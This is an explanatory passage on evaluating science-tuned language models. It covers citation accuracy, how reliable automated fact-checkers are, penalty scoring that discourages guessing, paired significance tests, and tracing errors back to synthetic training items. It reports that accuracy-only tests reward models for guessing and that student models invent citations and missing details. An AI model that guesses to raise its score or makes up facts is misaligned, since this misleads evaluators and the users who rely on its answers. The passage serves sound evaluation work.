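Some scores may have dropped for reasons other than invented content. OpenFActScore penalises short responses, and the two SciLitLLM models wrote shorter paragraphs than their base models. The S1-Base models wrote longer ones, so length can't explain their drop. All seven science-tuned models also listed fewer citations on average than their base models. SciTulu 70B listed 2.1 per prompt, compared with 5.1 for its base model, so it would have scored poorly even if most of those citations were real.

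A model's score can also fall because it gives no citations. SciLitLLM 7B gave no usable citations for 230 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with 1 for its base model. If each of those counted as zero, its average on the remaining prompts was about 0.23, and more than half of its drop came from missing citations rather than false ones. Leaving out such prompts barely raises the score of S1-Base 32B, which still falls from 0.37 to 0.26. Developers should report the share of real citations and the number of citations separately.

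It is also unclear which part of the training caused the drops. The four models with continued pretraining on scientific text lost 0.05 to 0.07 in claim support, while the three with only fine-tuning lost at most 0.02. This would fit the evidence that learning many new facts disturbs old ones. But the four models come from just two developers, and the training differed in many other ways that Abu Ahmad and colleagues could not control. They also did not set out to test synthetic text. OpenScholar, whose training included 130,000 synthetic examples, had the smallest of the five drops.

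### How far to trust the checkers

Abu Ahmad and colleagues had people check 958 claims made by two of the general models, GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. Each field had two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in it, who judged whether each claim was worth checking and then whether the evidence supported it. The table shows how well their judgements of support agreed, with kappa again correcting for chance.

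| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore with the annotators | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore with the annotators | 61% | 0.05 |

The annotators worked partly from web excerpts that VeriScore had found, which probably raised VeriScore's agreement with them. OpenFActScore, which produced the claim-support scores for all seven pairs, did barely better than chance. Random mistakes would tend to hide differences between models, so the five drops are still some evidence. But the tool could also be consistently biased against something that scientific training changes, such as length or vocabulary. The human check can't rule this out because it included none of the science-tuned models.

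A true claim can also fail OpenFActScore's check, because one review article doesn't contain everything about its subject. Sonar, which searches the web, had the lowest claim support of all 18 models, perhaps because it found facts that the reviews left out. VeriScore can instead pass false claims, because it accepts evidence from almost any website, and the site it used most for arts and humanities was Facebook.

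The two annotators often disagreed about claims that were too broad or vague. They agreed that "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" was worth checking, but disagreed about a claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" coatings for medical implants, because the claim included no comparison. Text made from papers commonly contains over-broad claims, so a developer should give annotators a rule for them, such as marking a claim as faulty if the paper's sample doesn't cover it.

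The citation check was much better, matching a person's judgment on 90% of 115 citations. But it tests only whether a work exists, and ten of the real citations had nothing to do with the topic, so someone still has to open a sample of the cited papers.

Experts can miss errors too, even in answers about their own papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) sorted a question-answering system's mistakes into 20 patterns in seven categories. They then had ten other scientists and engineers write questions about three of their own papers and judge the system's answers. The experts first commented freely, then went through a list of questions based on the error patterns.

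Before seeing the list, all ten experts noticed that the system had misread a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details without the list, compared with eight who did with it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that the few who caught false citations unaided did so by chance, for example when an expert saw a mistake in their own name.

The list may not account for the whole result, because the experts were also seeing the answers for a second time and there was no comparison group. Still, the result suggests dividing the work so that software checks whether citations exist and experts look for misreadings. The experts' list should include missing exceptions and answers to a different question from the one asked. For example, one expert asked how manufacturers make a certain optical part and instead got a mostly accurate description of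 its properties. If experts compare the base model with the student, they shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

### Scoring that doesn't reward guessing

Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, even though o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A developer who relies on accuracy could therefore mistake a student model's new habit of guessing for new knowledge.

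In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a confidence level t to each question and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the model's chance of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. A model that estimates p accurately therefore scores best by answering when p is above t and declining when it is below. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

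Suppose a base model and its student each get the same 100 questions. The base model replies "I don't know" to 25 of them. The student no longer gives that reply, and it answers 5 of those 25 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 15 | 25 | 60% | 45 | 15 |
| Student | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 30 | −40 |

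The student has the better accuracy but does worse on both of the other scores. At t = 0.75, it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Developers can also apply the penalty without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this to measure how products behave by default, using a penalty of 4 points, which corresponds to a confidence level of 80%. Its results are therefore a better guide to what ordinary users will see, whereas a stated rule tests whether a model can adjust to the stakes. Neither method gives the model a way to know how likely its answer is to be right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about a rescaled version of the same rule.

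Small models seem to follow stated rules badly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by always declining to answer. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average share of abstentions rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, which means the models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes.

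Training a model to abstain can be just as fragile. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to decline when its confidence was below a stated level, t. At t = 0.75, the model answered only 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the share answered to 93–94%. A developer should therefore test abstention with several ordinary prompts, and report for both models how many questions they answered, how many of those answers were right, and whether they answered fewer questions as t rose.

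Developers can also decide outside the model whether to keep an answer. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to turn the reply into a realistic probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5 this clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when the adjustment and the test used different sets of trivia questions, the method could do worse than always declining. For a student model trained on papers, the adjustment should use questions from the same field as the papers.

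The test also needs questions that nobody could answer from the papers. The invented trial reported nothing about side effects, so if a student names the most common side effect, its answer is a guess. If the base model answers "I don't know" and the student answers "nausea", training has probably taught the student to make up missing details.

### Telling a real change from luck

Suppose the base model and the student answer the same 1,000 questions, and the base model gets 700 right while the student gets 670. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the gap of 3 percentage points could easily be luck, since equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time.

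The developer can learn much more by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 640 | 60 |
| Base model wrong | 30 | 270 |

The 910 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. If training had made the student neither better nor worse, each of the other 90 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 90 tosses of a fair coin. The expected split is 45 to 45, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, and 60 is 15 above that. In general, with b changes for the worse and c for the better,

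$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{60-30}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 3.2$$

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about once in 500 tries (McNemar's test). The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 1.2 to 4.9 points, so the student very probably got worse, though perhaps not by much.

Whether a change is statistically significant depends partly on the number of questions. With 100 questions and the same percentages, 6 answers would get worse and 3 better, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about half the time. With thousands of questions, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. In SciFactCheck, the OpenScholar pair's drop of 0.022 in claim support was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. A developer should therefore look at the size of a change as well as its statistical significance.

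The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If 40 of the 60 new errors came from two papers, they may reflect two faults rather than 40, and it would be safer to count the papers on which the model got worse and those on which it got better. Running many tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%.

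A test result applies only to the model tested. Another model trained on the same text, with the examples in a different order, might get different questions wrong. Before attributing errors to the text, a developer should repeat the training two or three times, at least with a small model, and see which errors recur.

### From a wrong answer back to the paper

The 60 new errors are the best place to look for faults in the training text, because the base model didn't make them. Suppose one question is whether the drug in the invented trial helps patients over 65. The base model's answer was no, and the student's answer is that the drug lowers their score by 3.1 points.

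When the student model gets a question wrong, the developer should first check the reference answer against the paper, then reword the question and ask it again. The reference answer may be wrong, or the student may answer correctly on another try. If the paper confirms the reference answer and the student repeats the error, the error is worth tracing.

Next, the developer searches the training text for the drug's name, "3.1" and "over 65", then uses embeddings to find items that make similar claims in other words. Suppose this finds 12 items from the trial. Eleven give the main result but omit the exception. In the twelfth, a reasoning trace about a 70-year-old patient, the teacher concludes that the patient should expect the full 3.1 points.

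Each item should have a record of its source passage, the paper and the teacher's prompt, because the remedy for a fault depends on where it first appears. The trace's source passage contains the main result but not the sentence about older patients, which appears later in the paper. So the paper was right, the software converted it correctly, and the fault began when the pipeline gave the teacher too little of the paper.

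| Where the fault first appears | What to do with the items | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| The paper has a wrong or retracted result | Remove every item that relies on it | Other papers that repeat the result |
| The converted text differs from the PDF | Convert the paper again and rewrite the items | Papers with similar tables or equations |
| The passage lacks a condition | Rewrite the items from the whole paper | Other papers that state exceptions separately |
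| The teacher changed what the passage says | Correct or remove the item | Items written with the same prompt |
| The items are all correct | Keep them | Forgetting, and facts with similar names or wording |

Correcting only the false trace would leave 11 items that still give the result without its exception. The developer should rewrite all 12 and add a question about the older patients. It would also make sense to check other trials in the collection that report results by age, since the same pipeline probably lost their exceptions too.

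Finding a faulty item in the training text doesn't prove that it caused the model's error. A stronger test is to train three small student models on the original text and three on the corrected text, with the same settings. If all three models in the first group make the error and none in the second do, the faulty text probably caused it. If three of the six models made the error by chance, all three would be in the first group only 1 time in 20.

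The developer should retrain the final student from the base model. Training the faulty student further on the correction takes less compute, but plausible false claims can persist through that training, and the correction may disturb other facts. If full retraining takes too much compute to justify for a single error, the developer can save the correction for the next version and, until then, have the model look up the paper before it answers questions about the drug.

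After retraining, the developer has to run all six tests again, because a change that fixes one answer can break others. The 60 questions that guided the repairs are no longer a fair test, since the developer wrote training text with them in mind. The developer also needs new questions for the retrained student, including some from papers that nobody inspected during the repairs.
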